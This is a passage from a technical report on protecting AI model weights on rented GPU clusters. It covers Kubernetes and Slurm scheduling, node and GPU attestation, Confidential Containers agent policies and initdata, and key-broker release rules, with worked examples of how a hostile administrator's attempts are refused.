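| Direct request to the kubelet | Admission and the audit log | Accounts with certain permissions on nodes |
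| Direct write to etcd | Admission and the audit log | Anyone with a client certificate that etcd trusts |
| Preset node name | The scheduler | Anyone who may create pods |
| Binding request | The scheduler's choice of node | Accounts that may create bindings |

Static pods can also be hard to find. A node normally reports its static pods to the API server, but Kubernetes warns that a static pod with an invalid namespace name does not appear there, so only tools with access to the node can detect it. Static pods cannot mount secrets stored in the cluster, but they can mount directories from the host. STIG Viewer's *The Kubernetes kubelet staticPodPath must not enable static pods* (2026), one of the US Defense Department's hardening rules, rates enabling them as a high-severity finding. Control planes often run their own components as static pods, but worker nodes rarely need them, so the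 rental firm should disable static pods on worker nodes.

The kubelet's interface can execute commands in every container on its node. An account needs only "get" rights on `nodes/proxy` to use it this way, and an administrator might grant those rights to a monitoring tool as read-only access. For a confidential pod, the agent inside the VM has to block these commands.

A pod created with a node name already set skips the scheduler but still goes through admission, so the third rule in the example policy can reject it. The rule applies only to pod creation, because every pod has a node name once the scheduler has placed it. In a namespace without such a rule, a user can put a pod on any node with room for it, including one an administrator has reserved for other work.

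### How an attestation result can steer placement

A separate controller has to convert the verifier's result into a setting that the scheduler uses, because the scheduler does not read attestation evidence.

| Setting | Where it is | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Label | On the node | Pods that require the label can go only to nodes that have it |
| Taint | On the node | Pods without a matching toleration stay away, and one type of taint also evicts running pods |
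| Scheduling gate | On the pod | The scheduler leaves the pod alone until a controller removes the gate |

A node label's reliability depends on who can write it. KubeDojo's training course *Module 2.3* explains that the NodeRestriction admission plugin lets each kubelet modify only its own node's record and the pods on that node, so a compromised node cannot label other nodes. It also cannot give itself labels that begin with `node-restriction.kubernetes.io/`. The attestation result should be stored in a label with that prefix, and only the attestation controller should have permission to set it.

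NVIDIA's labels for confidential GPUs do not have this protection, and they record configuration rather than the outcome of a check. In the early-access version, an administrator may have to label a node as capable of confidential computing by hand. The label `nvidia.com/cc.mode.state` is "on" once a mode change finishes, even if that change turned confidential mode off. A pod that requires only this label could end up on an unprotected node, so it should also require `nvidia.com/cc.mode=on`.

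Some clusters also guard node records with a webhook. This is a useful extra layer but a poor defence on its own, because *Exploiting and detecting CVE-2021-25735* (Chierici, 2021) describes a flaw in the API server that let unauthorised node updates bypass a validating webhook.

An operator can instead have every new node start with an "unattested" taint, which the controller removes after a successful check. NodeRestriction stops a kubelet from removing its own taint, but a compromised machine could join the cluster without one. A required label is safer because an unapproved node does not have it.

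A NoExecute taint evicts pods already on a node, while deleting a label does not affect them. NoExecute also stops pods with a preset node name, whereas a NoSchedule taint affects only the scheduler. The company should therefore ask for both a label that its pods require and a NoExecute taint that the controller adds when a node fails.

A scheduling gate lets the company check a node for one particular pod. The company creates the pod with a gate, and a controller picks a candidate node and requests new evidence from it. If the evidence passes, the controller restricts the pod to that node and removes the gate. The controller can add this restriction because Kubernetes allows a gated pod's placement rules to become stricter, but not looser.

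#### Node identity, Keylime and SPIRE

A label is attached to a node's name, so it is only reliable if another machine cannot take that name. The standard tool for setting up a cluster on one's own hardware is kubeadm. Jeewa (2026), in *WG-Creation-Request*, points out that anyone with a valid joining token for a kubeadm cluster can register under any node name, including that of an existing node, and then receive secrets meant for that node. An impostor could inherit an "attested" label in the same way.

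Cluster API (2021), a project for managing clusters, proposed hardware attestation of node identity to stop such impersonation. Jeewa proposed bringing hardware attestation into Kubernetes itself through a new working group, which first met on October 14, 2026. Until the group produces a common method, operators have to add their own.

One option is Keylime, an open-source attestation system for TPMs. An agent on each node supplies evidence, and a central verifier repeatedly checks it against approved measurements. A controller connecting Keylime to Kubernetes could then use the result to set the labels and taints described above.

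SPIRE checks a node and then a program before issuing a short-lived certificate that identifies the program. The strength of the node check depends on the chosen method. One method accepts a token from Kubernetes as proof that the node belongs to the cluster, but the token does not show what software the node started. The built-in TPM method proves that the node has a particular device key but does not compare boot measurements.

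The second check also relies on the host. Teleport's *Workload Attestation* describes the same kind of check in a commercial product. Its agent takes a program's process number and queries the local kubelet for the pod it belongs to. This is attestation in a looser sense, since a compromised kubelet could return a false answer. A SPIRE certificate can control which services a pod may contact, but does not by itself affect where the scheduler puts the pod.

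Kubernetes v1.37 can also issue certificates to pods directly. The kubelet handles the private keys, so a hostile host could copy them. A confidential pod should create its key inside the VM instead.

Checking a node before it joins the cluster takes little time. *Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge* (2024) tested TPM attestation for machines in physically exposed places. Attestation added 10.28 seconds on average to a node's startup, and the whole enrolment took 20.91 seconds.

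How much protection these settings give depends on how the pod runs. The host's software can read everything in an ordinary container, so sending the pod to an attested host is a security measure. In our company's confidential VMs, the broker controls whether the weights become readable, so a label mainly keeps pods off machines where the broker would refuse them anyway.

### Can Kubernetes require an attested GPU?

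Labels and taints apply to whole nodes, while Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA), Kubernetes' newer system for assigning GPUs and other hardware, works with individual devices. A driver publishes a list of devices with attributes such as model and memory size, and a pod's claim can select devices by those attributes. A driver could publish an "attested" attribute in the same way, but it would be only as reliable as the driver.

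Device taints became stable in v1.37. According to Kubernetes, a driver can taint one of its devices, and an administrator can taint devices across the cluster with an object called a DeviceTaintRule. Kubernetes then keeps new pods off the device and can evict pods that already use it. If one GPU in a machine reported outdated firmware, an operator could taint that GPU and leave the others in use. This would not help the company, because each of its pods needs all eight GPUs.

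Binding conditions, in beta since v1.36, make the scheduler wait. It chooses a node and reserves the device, but Kubernetes says that it delays the final assignment until the device is ready. With attestation as the condition, the sequence would be:

1. The scheduler reserves a GPU for the pod.
2. A controller sends a nonce to the GPU's node and has the returned evidence verified.
3. If the evidence passes, the controller marks the condition as met, and the scheduler binds the pod.
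4. If it fails, the controller reports the failure, and the scheduler can look for another GPU.

These features could be used for attestation, but that is not yet an established use. Kubernetes' announcements mention faulty hardware, maintenance, reserved devices and devices that need time to attach, but not attestation. NVIDIA's early-access software for confidential containers uses the older device plugin system for its GPUs instead of DRA, and attestation takes place inside the VM when the pod needs a secret.

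That timing is hard to avoid because the GPU sets up its encrypted session with the driver in the pod's VM, which does not exist until after binding. A binding condition could reject a GPU with the wrong firmware early, but the broker would still have to check the GPU again once the VM is running.

### When one machine of a group fails

The company's fine-tuning job needs two pods, one on each machine. The default scheduler places pods one at a time. If only machine A has the "attested" label, the pod on A starts and occupies eight GPUs while it waits for the second pod, which the scheduler cannot place.

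Gang scheduling, in beta since v1.37, prevents this. It treats the pods as a group with a minimum size, `minCount`, and binds none of them until it has found room for that many. In Kubernetes' example, the minimum for a Job with the gang policy defaults to its number of parallel pods, which would be two for the company. If B fails attestation before placement, neither pod starts, and A's GPUs remain available for other work. The Job setting moves to beta in v1.38 but stays off by default, so the rental firm would have to enable it.

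The guarantee covers only placement. If both pods start and the broker then rejects B's evidence, the scheduler does not undo the placement, and A's pod holds its GPUs while it waits. The job's own software needs a time limit, after which it stops waiting and releases both machines. In the meantime, the broker protects the weights by releasing the key only when both VMs have passed.

A failure during training causes a similar problem. A NoExecute taint on node B evicts only the pods on B, so the pod on node A stalls until the job restarts. A job can specify that its pods must all stop together, but the Kubernetes documentation describes this setting for preemption, when a more important workload takes their place.

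Group placement can also make a single failure worse. Kubernetes can require all of a job's pods to run in one rack so that the network between them is fast. If a job needs eight machines in one rack and every rack has exactly eight, one failed check makes the whole rack unusable for that job. A provider that offers such racks should keep a spare machine in each.

In v1.37 a controller can lower `minCount` while a job exists, so a training program that can run on fewer machines could continue without the failed one. The company's job needs all sixteen GPUs, so it cannot continue this way.

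### How old is the check when the pod starts?

A label records the result of an earlier check, and the node may have changed since. Suppose a controller checks each node every five minutes, each check takes ten seconds, and updating the label takes one second. Suppose also that starting a pod takes 150 seconds, mostly to download the image. That startup time is realistic for confidential containers, because a large image can take longer than two minutes to download inside the VM. NVIDIA therefore tells operators to raise the kubelet's two-minute time limit to more than five minutes.

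| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Machine A produces evidence, which passes |
| 12:01:00 | An attacker alters the host's software in a way that the next check can detect |
| 12:04:50 | The scheduler binds a pod to A, which still has its label |
| 12:05:00 | A produces new evidence |
| 12:05:10 | The verifier rejects the evidence |
| 12:05:11 | The controller removes the label |
| 12:07:20 | The pod's container starts on A |

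The container still starts, more than two minutes after the controller removed the label, because the scheduler does not reconsider a pod it has already bound. If the controller had also added a NoExecute taint at 12:05:11, Kubernetes would have ordered the pod's removal before its container started. But the kubelet on A has to carry out that order, and an attacker who controls the host can stop it from doing so.

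In the worst case, the scheduler binds the pod just before the label disappears. The last successful evidence is then 300 + 10 + 1 + 150 = 461 seconds old when the container starts. The table compares this with other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Calculation in seconds | Greatest age of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Node check every five minutes | 300 + 10 + 1 + 150 | 7 minutes 41 seconds |
| Node check every 30 seconds | 30 + 10 + 1 + 150 | 3 minutes 11 seconds |
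| Scheduling gate with a new check for each pod | 10 + 1 + 150 | 2 minutes 41 seconds |
| Key broker checks the running VM | The check itself, plus network delay | A few seconds |

Checking ten times as often reduces a check's maximum age by less than 60%, because the pod takes just as long to start. If an eight-GPU VM took 30 minutes to boot, as on the platform Clipp described, even a new check for each pod would be more than half an hour old when the container started.

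The key broker avoids most of this delay because it requests evidence after the VM has booted, when the pod needs the key. Its evidence also covers the VM that will hold the weights, whereas a node check covers the host. The company can therefore use node checks every few minutes to avoid wasted starts, as long as the pod receives no secrets until the broker approves it. This means the pod can't use passwords or access tokens stored as ordinary Kubernetes secrets, because the kubelet delivers those based only on the pod's placement. Once the broker has released the key, only repeated checks can detect a change.

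## Who decides if the control plane itself is not trusted?

The Kubernetes rules described so far protect the company only if the rental firm runs the control plane honestly. Without that assumption, the argument has four steps:

1. A cluster administrator can delete an admission policy, give an unchecked node the "attested" label, or change a pod's specification on its way to the node.
2. The scheduler's choice of an "attested" node therefore proves nothing to the owner of the weights, because the administrator controls everything that choice depends on.
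3. A pod's Kubernetes identity proves no more. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the ordinary method, in which a pod presents a service account and the secrets broker takes the control plane's word for it. An administrator can start any pod under that account.
4. The binding decision has to come from parts of the system that the administrator cannot alter unnoticed. These are the measured software inside the confidential VM, which can refuse the host's commands, and a key broker that someone else runs.

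The scheduler still picks the machine, but a bad choice now costs the company time instead of its weights.

The administrator can still refuse service. Asad and colleagues conclude that a hostile control plane in C8s could only do that, and could not read data or obtain keys.

An administrator can also refuse selectively. Suppose the company finds a flaw in its serving image and releases a corrected version. An administrator who wants to exploit the flaw could block the new version and leave the old one running. The company can make its broker reject the old image, but copies that already have the key keep it. The company's only remedies are to shut down the service or move to another provider.

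### How Confidential Containers checks a pod from inside

Confidential Containers (CoCo) is an open-source project that runs each pod in its own confidential VM, using Kata Containers to manage the VMs. By August 2026, Red Hat had declared its version of CoCo ready for production use with GPU workloads on customers' own servers.

With ordinary Kata pods, the host downloads the container image and shares the unpacked files with the VM. An untrusted host could read or change those files, so CoCo downloads and unpacks images inside the VM, where they take up memory. In an overview from June 2026, Red Hat gives a default of 2,048 MB of memory for the whole VM and warns that a container will not start if the VM is too small for its image. For a larger image, users have to set a larger VM size in the pod's specification and request that amount of memory from Kubernetes so that the scheduler counts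 it.

The VM still has to take some instructions from the host. A program on the host sends commands to an agent inside the VM, for example to create a container or copy a file. Kata's designers treated the host as trusted, so the agent originally carried out its commands. Valdez, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Crossing Shifted Moats*, examined all 38 commands and found nine that could leak data and thirteen that could interfere with the workload. In experiments, they read a container's memory by starting a rogue container next to it, changed the VM's clock and overwrote critical files. Memory encryption could not prevent these attacks, because software inside the VM carried out the commands.

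CoCo's answer is the agent policy, a file of rules that the agent applies to every command from the host. For our company, the central rules would look like this:

```rego
package agent_policy

default CreateContainerRequest := false
default ExecProcessRequest := false

CreateContainerRequest if {
  some s in input.storages
  s.source == "registry.example.com/serve@sha256:aaaa..."
}
```

The agent will create a container only from the listed image and will refuse to run extra commands in it, which is how an administrator would open a shell. A complete policy must also permit routine operations, such as starting a container the agent has created. The default policy is permissive, and Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* tells users to replace it in production, or at least to block extra commands.

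A tool can generate the policy from the pod's specification. Contrast, a product built on the same Kata technology, does this, and according to Edgeless Systems' *Policies*, the result fixes the exact image, the command and its arguments, and forbids additional environment variables. Edgeless Systems also lists what the policy misses:

- The host can start containers in any order or leave some out.
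- It can omit environment variables.
- Nothing checks the contents of mounted volumes, including configuration files that Kubernetes supplies.

If the company relied on a second container to filter outgoing connections, the host could use these gaps to start the model without the filter. If the company turned off prompt logging with an environment variable, the host could drop the variable. The company should therefore make the safe behaviour the default in the serving image, and have the serving program confirm that the filter is running before it requests the key.

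#### How the policy enters the evidence

Each workload needs its own policy, but CoCo's VM images are generic. The developers presented a solution at the open-source conference FOSDEM: deliver the policy as separate configuration and link it to the hardware evidence. This configuration, called initdata, is a text document that contains the agent policy, the key broker's address and settings for downloading images. The user attaches it to the pod as an annotation.

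The document passes through the control plane and the host, either of which could change it. Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* explains how the VM detects a change. When the host launches the VM, it supplies a hash of the document, and the processor records the hash in the signed evidence, in the MRCONFIGID field on Intel TDX or the HOSTDATA field on AMD SEV-SNP. Software inside the VM then hashes the document it received. If the two hashes differ, the pod does not start.

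This comparison alone is not enough, because the host supplies both the document and the hash and would pass if it replaced both. The broker also has to compare the hash in the evidence with the one the company expects.

Initdata protects the policy from changes but does not keep it secret. Edgeless Systems warns that anyone with permission to read pods can read the policy. If an environment variable gets its value from a Kubernetes secret, the generated policy may contain that value in plain text.

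#### How Trustee decides on a key

Trustee, CoCo's key broker, applies an attestation policy and a resource policy, according to Confidential Containers' *Policies*. The attestation policy compares the evidence with reference values and grades the result, with "affirming" as the best grade. The resource policy then determines whether a VM with that grade may have the secret it requested.

The default resource policy is far too lax for model weights because it releases secrets to any VM with evidence from a real TEE, whatever software the VM runs. Red Hat offers a "permissive" profile for development that allows every request. Requiring the grade "affirming" is better but still incomplete. The grade generally reflects the software that booted the VM, so the company's rule also has to specify the expected initdata.

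The company should also run Trustee on a cluster that it controls. In Red Hat's instructions, an administrator stores each secret as an ordinary Kubernetes secret in Trustee's namespace, and Asad and colleagues point out that the API server can always read such secrets in plain text. If Trustee ran on the rental firm's cluster, an administrator there could read the key without attestation. Red Hat's version can also keep the keys in HashiCorp Vault, a separate system for storing secrets.

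Some secrets in CoCo remain exposed. As of June 2026, Red Hat said the password for a private image registry was still visible to the node. Our company should limit that password to read-only access and assume the rental firm knows it.

### When an admission tool edits the pod

Initdata is easy to get wrong, and a malformed document can stop a pod from starting. In May 2026, CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, published a proposal to have the admission tool Kyverno automatically add the right runtime class and initdata to every pod in certain namespaces.

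But Kyverno runs in the control plane, which CoCo treats as hostile. According to CNCF, Kyverno only saves work and does not establish trust. The application security team writes the initdata and runs the attestation server, while the platform team's Kyverno policy attaches the initdata to each pod. If someone in the control plane changes the initdata, its hash changes, and the security team's server can detect this before releasing anything.

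The proposal works for initdata because Kyverno only attaches a document that its owner already knows. Edits to the rest of the pod are harder to reconcile with a strict agent policy. If the rental firm's Kyverno adds a logging container after the company generates its policy, the agent will block it, because nothing inside the VM can distinguish a helpful addition from an attack.

Edgeless Systems warns that the policy must be generated in an environment the workload's owner trusts, because a policy generated inside the cluster after Kyverno has made its edits would allow whatever Kyverno had added, including a container that a hostile administrator had slipped in.

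Since the company runs only a few kinds of pod, it should write its own initdata and have the rental firm exempt its namespace from all automatic edits. It could instead ask the firm for the edited specification, review it and generate the policy from that, but every later change to the firm's Kyverno rules would then require a new review and a new entry in the broker.

### The image gap

As noted earlier, a VM's boot measurements leave out the container image. Asad and colleagues call this the "image gap." Two VMs can have identical boot measurements while one runs the company's model server and the other runs an attacker's program.

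Confidential Containers' *Get Attestation* describes how, if workloads can request evidence for their own purposes, an attacker can start a different container on the same VM image and obtain evidence that a verifier would accept as the owner's. The recommended defence is to put something specific to the owner in the initdata, such as the public key of the owner's broker.

Measuring the image at boot would close the gap, but an older Red Hat article gives two reasons against it. Hashing an image of several gigabytes slows pod startup, and the image would have to be part of the VM's boot software, so every kind of pod would need its own VM image.

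C8s instead measures something small that controls which images the VM accepts. The three methods outlined earlier differ in how much work they take and what they prove.

| Method | What the owner does for a new image | What a verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| List of image hashes in the measured configuration | Publishes a new configuration and reference value | The VM can run only the listed images |
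| Owner's public key in the measured configuration | Signs the image | The VM can run only images that the owner signed |
| Encrypted image | Encrypts the image and sets a release rule for its key | Only approved VMs can read the image |

Asad and colleagues say that hash lists scale poorly when a platform runs many short-lived workloads. They make signing the default for platforms with many customers, because each customer registers a key once and can then deploy new images without the platform's help. But anyone who steals the signing key can run their own image in a VM that passes every check. With a hash list, the thief would also have to change the broker's reference values.

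Encryption needs one of the other two methods alongside it, because a VM that can decrypt the company's image might also accept someone else's unencrypted one.

These methods are still new. By April 2026, Asad and colleagues had deployed hash lists and signing for only a small number of workloads. CoCo supports hash lists and signature requirements through initdata, but in June 2026 Red Hat was still working on encrypted images for CRI-O, the container runtime it uses.

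#### The node-side check in C8s

When a confidential VM contains a whole node, C8s uses the plugin described earlier to check container images against a signed list. The list is stored on the node, so an administrator cannot influence the check by interrupting a connection to the control plane. The plugin blocks rejected containers before they start.

The protection depends on who can change the list of authorised images. In C8s, the cluster's operator chooses the images and signs the list. C8s's certificate service shows outsiders only the current list and the previous one, so an operator could add a malicious image, use it, and then hide the entry by updating the list twice. Asad and colleagues plan a permanent public log of all versions, which would expose this. Until that log exists, the company should hold the list's signing key itself.

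The plugin, as Asad and colleagues describe it, checks an image's hash but not the command that the container runs. An administrator might start an approved image with a different command, such as one that copies files to an outside address. Their list of attacks by a hostile control plane also omits the simplest one, opening a shell in an approved container. They conclude that such an attacker can only deny service, but this is too strong unless something on the node, such as CoCo's agent policy, blocks both attacks.

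C8s covers an attack that key release cannot stop, in which an administrator leaves the model alone but redirects its users to a fake service that collects their prompts. Requests arrive at a router in its own confidential VM, and users' software can verify the router's attestation evidence. The router forwards requests only to pods with a certificate from the certificate service, which issues certificates only after attestation. An administrator can add a fake pod to the cluster's list of destinations, but the router will not connect to it.

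#### Releasing a key without holding it

C8s releases a key only if the VM's measurements and firmware version are acceptable, the container image is on the signed list, and the rule for that key permits this combination of VM and image. Two customers can therefore use the same hardware without either workload being able to obtain the other's keys.

C8s can deliver the key in two ways. In the recommended mode, the certificate service forwards the VM's evidence to a separate service that the key's owner runs. That service verifies the evidence again and encrypts the key so that only the VM can read it, so the certificate service handles only ciphertext. In the fallback mode, the certificate service fetches the readable key from the owner's existing key management system and passes it on, so an attacker who had taken over the certificate service could read every key that passed through it.

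The fallback exists because many cloud key systems can release a key to an approved client but cannot encrypt it for a third party. If the rental firm or a vendor operates the certificate service, our company should insist on the recommended mode, even though it requires running one more service.

### Many pods in one attested VM

Yang and colleagues wanted evidence for each pod without running a separate VM for each. Their system, dstack-capsule, runs many pods in one confidential VM on Intel TDX and puts each pod's identity in a 64-byte field of the signed quote. That identity is credible only if ordinary pods cannot gain control of the node.

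Some system software, such as the storage and network drivers, needs extensive rights to set up the node. Yang and colleagues therefore divide the node's life into two phases. During setup, an agent on the node records its own configuration and public key in the register RTMR3, and the node accepts privileged system pods. The cluster's controller then triggers the "privilege fuse", which makes the agent stop adding to the register and write a marker that survives a restart. After that, the node refuses every new pod that requests privileged mode or access to the host's network, processes or files. Changing a privileged component requires a restart and new measurements.

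TDX has no command that locks a register, so "frozen" means only that the approved software stops adding to it. If other software added something later, the register's value would change and a verifier would reject the node.

The control plane triggers the fuse, so a hostile administrator could delay it or try to get their own privileged pod onto the node first. The agent records the fuse in the event log and also records the configuration of privileged pods that it admits during setup. A verifier should examine both, since a node still in the setup phase may also run approved software.

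After setup, a pod requests evidence from the agent through a local socket. The agent identifies the caller from the kernel's records and ignores any identity the pod supplies. It then hashes together the pod's ID, its workload name, a hash of its full specification and any data the pod wants to include, such as a nonce. The result goes into the quote. In one test, a pod that tried to pass as another received evidence with its own identity. In another test, starting 20 pods left RTMR3 unchanged.

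#### What the tests measured

Yang and colleagues compared dstack-capsule with version 0.15.0 of CoCo.

| Measurement | dstack-capsule | CoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Time to start a pod, average of 5 runs | 6.25 seconds | 8.85 seconds |
| Memory for each additional idle pod | About 2 MB | About 2,075 MB |
| Time to produce evidence, average of 20 runs | About 24 milliseconds | Not reported |

The difference in start time, about 29%, has little relevance to AI workloads. The test pods ran a tiny program that does nothing, from an image the machine had already stored. Saving 2.6 seconds would not noticeably help a model server that spends minutes loading weights.

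The memory result is more striking, but CoCo's figure is very close to the 2,048 MB that Red Hat gives as the default size of a CoCo VM. It therefore probably reflects that default more than the needs of the VM's software, which Asad and colleagues put at a few hundred megabytes. Even at 300 MB, each CoCo pod would use 150 times as much additional memory as a dstack-capsule pod, though dstack-capsule also needs a fixed 793 MB per node. On a 64 GB VM, Yang and colleagues ran 86 idle dstack-capsule pods before reaching Kubernetes' limit on pods per node. They estimate that CoCo would run out of memory at about 30 pods.

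The saving is irrelevant to our company, whose single pod fills a machine.

The 24 milliseconds, measured under a light load, include 17 for the agent and 7 for the hardware, but exclude the network and the verifier's work. None of the tests used a GPU, and Yang and colleagues leave GPU evidence to future work. They also did not measure the speed of the encrypted storage and network that separate the pods. They describe the test servers as Ice Lake machines, but that processor generation predates TDX, so at least that detail must be wrong.

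### Can Confidential Containers attest a pod's content?

Yang and colleagues justify their design partly by claiming that CoCo's evidence can confirm that a trusted Linux kernel is running, but not that a specific pod is running with specific images and environment variables.

The claim is accurate for CoCo's default behaviour. CoCo's documentation says that workloads with different images can produce interchangeable reports. The older Red Hat article, which does not mention initdata, says that CoCo neither measures nor attests container images.

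The claim is wrong about what CoCo can do. An owner can list the permitted image hashes in the agent policy and put the policy in the initdata, whose hash the processor signs. A verifier that recognises the hash can confirm that the VM's software will refuse any other image. Contrast extends this to commands and arguments. The hardware signs the rules, not the image, but the guarantee is similar as long as the approved agent enforces them.

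The two systems differ more in what their evidence covers. Contrast's generated policy allows the host to omit a container or an environment variable. In dstack-capsule, the hash covers the whole specification, so removing either would change the evidence. The hash also covers the list of network destinations that the pod may contact. But the specification names configuration files without including their contents, and it can name an image by a tag such as "latest", which the registry can later attach to a different image. An owner who wants the evidence to identify the exact images still has to specify them by hash.

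CoCo provides stronger evidence of identity because the processor fixes the initdata hash at launch, and nothing in the VM can change it afterwards. In dstack-capsule, the agent writes each pod's identity, so the evidence is only as reliable as the kernel that the pods share, as with confidential nodes. For a company protecting one valuable model, CoCo with a strict policy is the safer choice.

*Get Attestation* still says initdata works only when a cloud provider creates a separate VM for each pod, while Red Hat's June 2026 overview describes using initdata on customers' own servers, so users should check which version of CoCo they have.

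### How the company's key is released or refused

Suppose the company restarts its inference service on machine A. It has already written an initdata document that contains the serving image's hash, a ban on extra commands and the broker's address. The company has also entered the document's hash, which begins with 7c41, in the broker's release rule.

1. The company submits the pod with the initdata attached, and the scheduler picks machine A.
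2. Kata starts a confidential VM with all eight GPUs and passes it the document. The processor records the hash 7c41 in MRCONFIGID.
3. Software in the VM hashes the document, also gets 7c41 and continues.
4. The host tells the agent to create the serving container. The image is on the list, so the VM downloads it and starts the container.
5. The serving program requests the model's key from a service inside the VM. That service contacts the broker, receives a nonce and returns the TDX quote and the GPU reports.
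6. The broker has the processor and GPU evidence verified. Both pass, the initdata hash is 7c41, and the rule allows this workload to have this key.
7. The broker encrypts the key so that only this VM can read it. The serving program downloads the encrypted weights and decrypts them in the VM's protected memory.

Suppose an administrator at the rental firm wants to copy the weights. They edit one line of the initdata so that the agent permits extra commands, planning to open a shell once the key arrives. The edited document's hash begins with e90b.

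The first five steps still succeed. The host supplies the new hash together with the new document, so the VM finds no mismatch and the container starts. In step 6, the quote is genuine and the boot measurements are correct, but MRCONFIGID contains e90b. The broker refuses the request, so the administrator has a shell in a VM that holds only encrypted weights. Under Trustee's default resource policy, the same request would have succeeded.

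The administrator could try other changes:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Supply the edited document with the original hash | The VM finds a mismatch and the pod does not start |
| Replace the VM's software with a version that skips this comparison | The boot measurements change and the broker refuses |
| Request a different container image | The agent refuses to create the container |
| Start the pod as an ordinary container | The pod has no valid evidence and the broker refuses |
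| Leave out an environment variable | The broker may still release the key, because the policy might not require the variable |

An attacker who could edit the broker's rule would not need any of these. NVIDIA says its design does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator, so every change to the rule should require approval from two employees.

The broker's log should also record which value caused each refusal. An unexpected hash can come from an attack, or from an employee who updated the initdata and forgot to update the rule. The service stays down in both cases, and the company needs to know quickly whether to correct its rule or confront the rental firm.

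## How can the same be done under Slurm?

Suppose the rental firm offers its machines through Slurm instead of Kubernetes. According to SchedMD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Slurm runs most of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. An employee of our company would log in to a shared machine, write a script that lists the resources the job needs and the commands it runs, and submit it as a batch job. The controller then sends the job to its nodes. On each node, a program called slurmd starts the job under the employee's ordinary Unix account. Slurmd itself normally has root (full administrator) rights.

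The job usually runs directly on the host's operating system and reads its data from a file system that all the nodes share. The published security measures of LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, are typical (LUMI, 2026). Standard Unix permissions control access to all data in LUMI's file system, and every member of a project can read the project's working area.

These permissions depend on user IDs, and root can take on any user's ID. *A Secure Workflow for Shared HPC Systems* (Nolte, Sarmiento Sabater and colleagues, 2022) describes how an intruder with root rights on a single node could therefore read a user's shared files, log in to the nodes where that user's jobs are running, and submit new jobs in the user's name.

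Slurm has no built-in equivalent of Kubernetes' admission policies. It does let a site run its own checks at several stages.

### Where a site can add checks

| Stage | Mechanism | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Job-submit plugin | None is active by default |
| Submission | Partitions and accounts | They rely on the user's ID |
| Node choice | Node features and constraints | The scheduler does not check what a feature stands for |
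| Between and during jobs | Health-check program | It is off by default |
| Job start | Prolog script | It runs on the machine it is checking |
| Start of each job step | SPANK plugin | If the plugin is "optional", a failure only causes a warning |
| Running job | cgroup limits on devices | They are off by default |

A job-submit plugin can run a Lua script that rejects or changes a request, for example to require a certain partition. The controller runs one copy of the script at a time and holds internal locks while it runs, so the script should not wait for a remote verifier. *Too many associations* (Jackson, 2023) concludes from the controller's code that every submission route seems to call the plugin, so users probably cannot avoid it by submitting jobs through Slurm's programming interface.

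**Partitions and features.** A partition is a named group of nodes that a site can reserve for certain users. The controller caches group memberships for ten minutes by default, so someone who has just lost access may still be able to submit jobs. A feature is a text label on a node, and a job can require it with `--constraint=attested`. Slurm can collect features from scripts on the nodes, but a service outside the node should set the `attested` feature, for the same reason as with Kubernetes labels.

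The health-check program runs as root when slurmd starts, before the node registers with the controller. It then runs again at an interval the site chooses. The program itself has to take a bad node out of service. By default all nodes run it at the same moment, so a cluster of 1,000 nodes would send its verifier 1,000 requests at once. Slurm has an option that spreads the checks over the interval.

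SPANK plugins add code that runs when a job launches. A prolog normally runs once per job on each node, but a SPANK plugin can attest the node again before every step of the job, and one job can contain thousands of steps. SchedMD's *SPANK* explains that the job ends if a "required" plugin fails. But Slurm ignores a missing plugin configuration file, so anyone who can delete that file from a node can turn off the check without causing an error.

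Slurm can use cgroups to restrict a job to the GPUs it was assigned. This restriction is off by default, according to SchedMD's *cgroup.conf* page. Without it, two jobs on one node could open each other's GPUs. The page also advises sites to install the pam_slurm_adopt module, because users could otherwise escape the limits by logging in to the node over SSH. Another Slurm setting allows jobs to share a node only if they have the same user, group or account.

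### What a failed prolog does

The prolog is the natural place for attestation because slurmd runs it as root just before the job starts. If the prolog returns a nonzero exit code, Slurm drains the node, so the node accepts no new jobs. According to SchedMD's *Prolog and Epilog Guide*, Slurm returns the job to the queue and holds it there unless the site has changed that setting. Without the hold, Slurm can retry a batch job automatically, by default up to five times.

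An operator has to deal with the node and the job separately. In a post to Slurm's mailing list, Ratnasamy (2025) described a job that still showed "Launch failed requeue held" after its node had returned to service.

Draining is the right response when a machine fails attestation, since it also protects other users' jobs, but a poor one when the check itself is faulty. TensorWave's *Custom Prolog and Epilog scripts*, a guide from a GPU cloud company, warns that one faulty script can bring down an entire cluster. If the verifier were unreachable, every node that tried to start a job would drain. To avoid this, a site can first test the connection to the verifier in PrologSlurmctld, a script that runs on the controller. When that script fails, Slurm requeues a batch job but does not drain its nodes.

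Slurm's default timing is also unsuitable for a job on several nodes. The prolog runs on a node only when the job's first step arrives there, so the first node could start work before the second has been checked. The `Alloc` setting runs the prolog on every node as soon as Slurm assigns them, but the controller still launches the batch script when the first node finishes its prolog. Adding `DeferBatch` makes the controller wait until every node has finished.

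### A prolog that attests both machines

Our company's fine-tuning job needs machines A and B and a key that decrypts the weights and training data. The company runs its key broker outside the cluster. The Slurm configuration would include these two lines:

```
Prolog=/etc/slurm/attest.sh
PrologFlags=Alloc,DeferBatch
```

The prolog itself can be short:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
exec /usr/local/sbin/attest-node \
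  --broker https://broker.example.com \
  --job "$SLURM_JOB_ID" --timeout 8
```

`attest-node` stands for a program that the site would have to write. The script gives its full path because Slurm sets no search path for prologs. The limit is eight seconds because SchedMD advises that a prolog should finish within the message timeout, which is ten seconds by default. Judging by the EnclaveX tests, eight seconds should normally be enough, but the company should test it with eight GPUs and a real network.

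1. The company submits the job on hold, registers its ID and the number of nodes with the broker, and then releases it.
2. Slurm assigns A and B. On each machine, the prolog creates a key pair and requests a nonce from the broker.
3. Each machine returns its evidence, which includes a hash of the nonce, the new public key and the GPU reports.
4. The broker verifies the evidence and records which machines have passed. The prolog exits with zero on a machine that passed and with one on a machine that failed.
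5. After both prologs succeed, the controller sends out the batch script, and the job requests its data key.
6. The broker checks that two different machines passed for this job within the last minute. It then encrypts the data key separately for each machine's public key.

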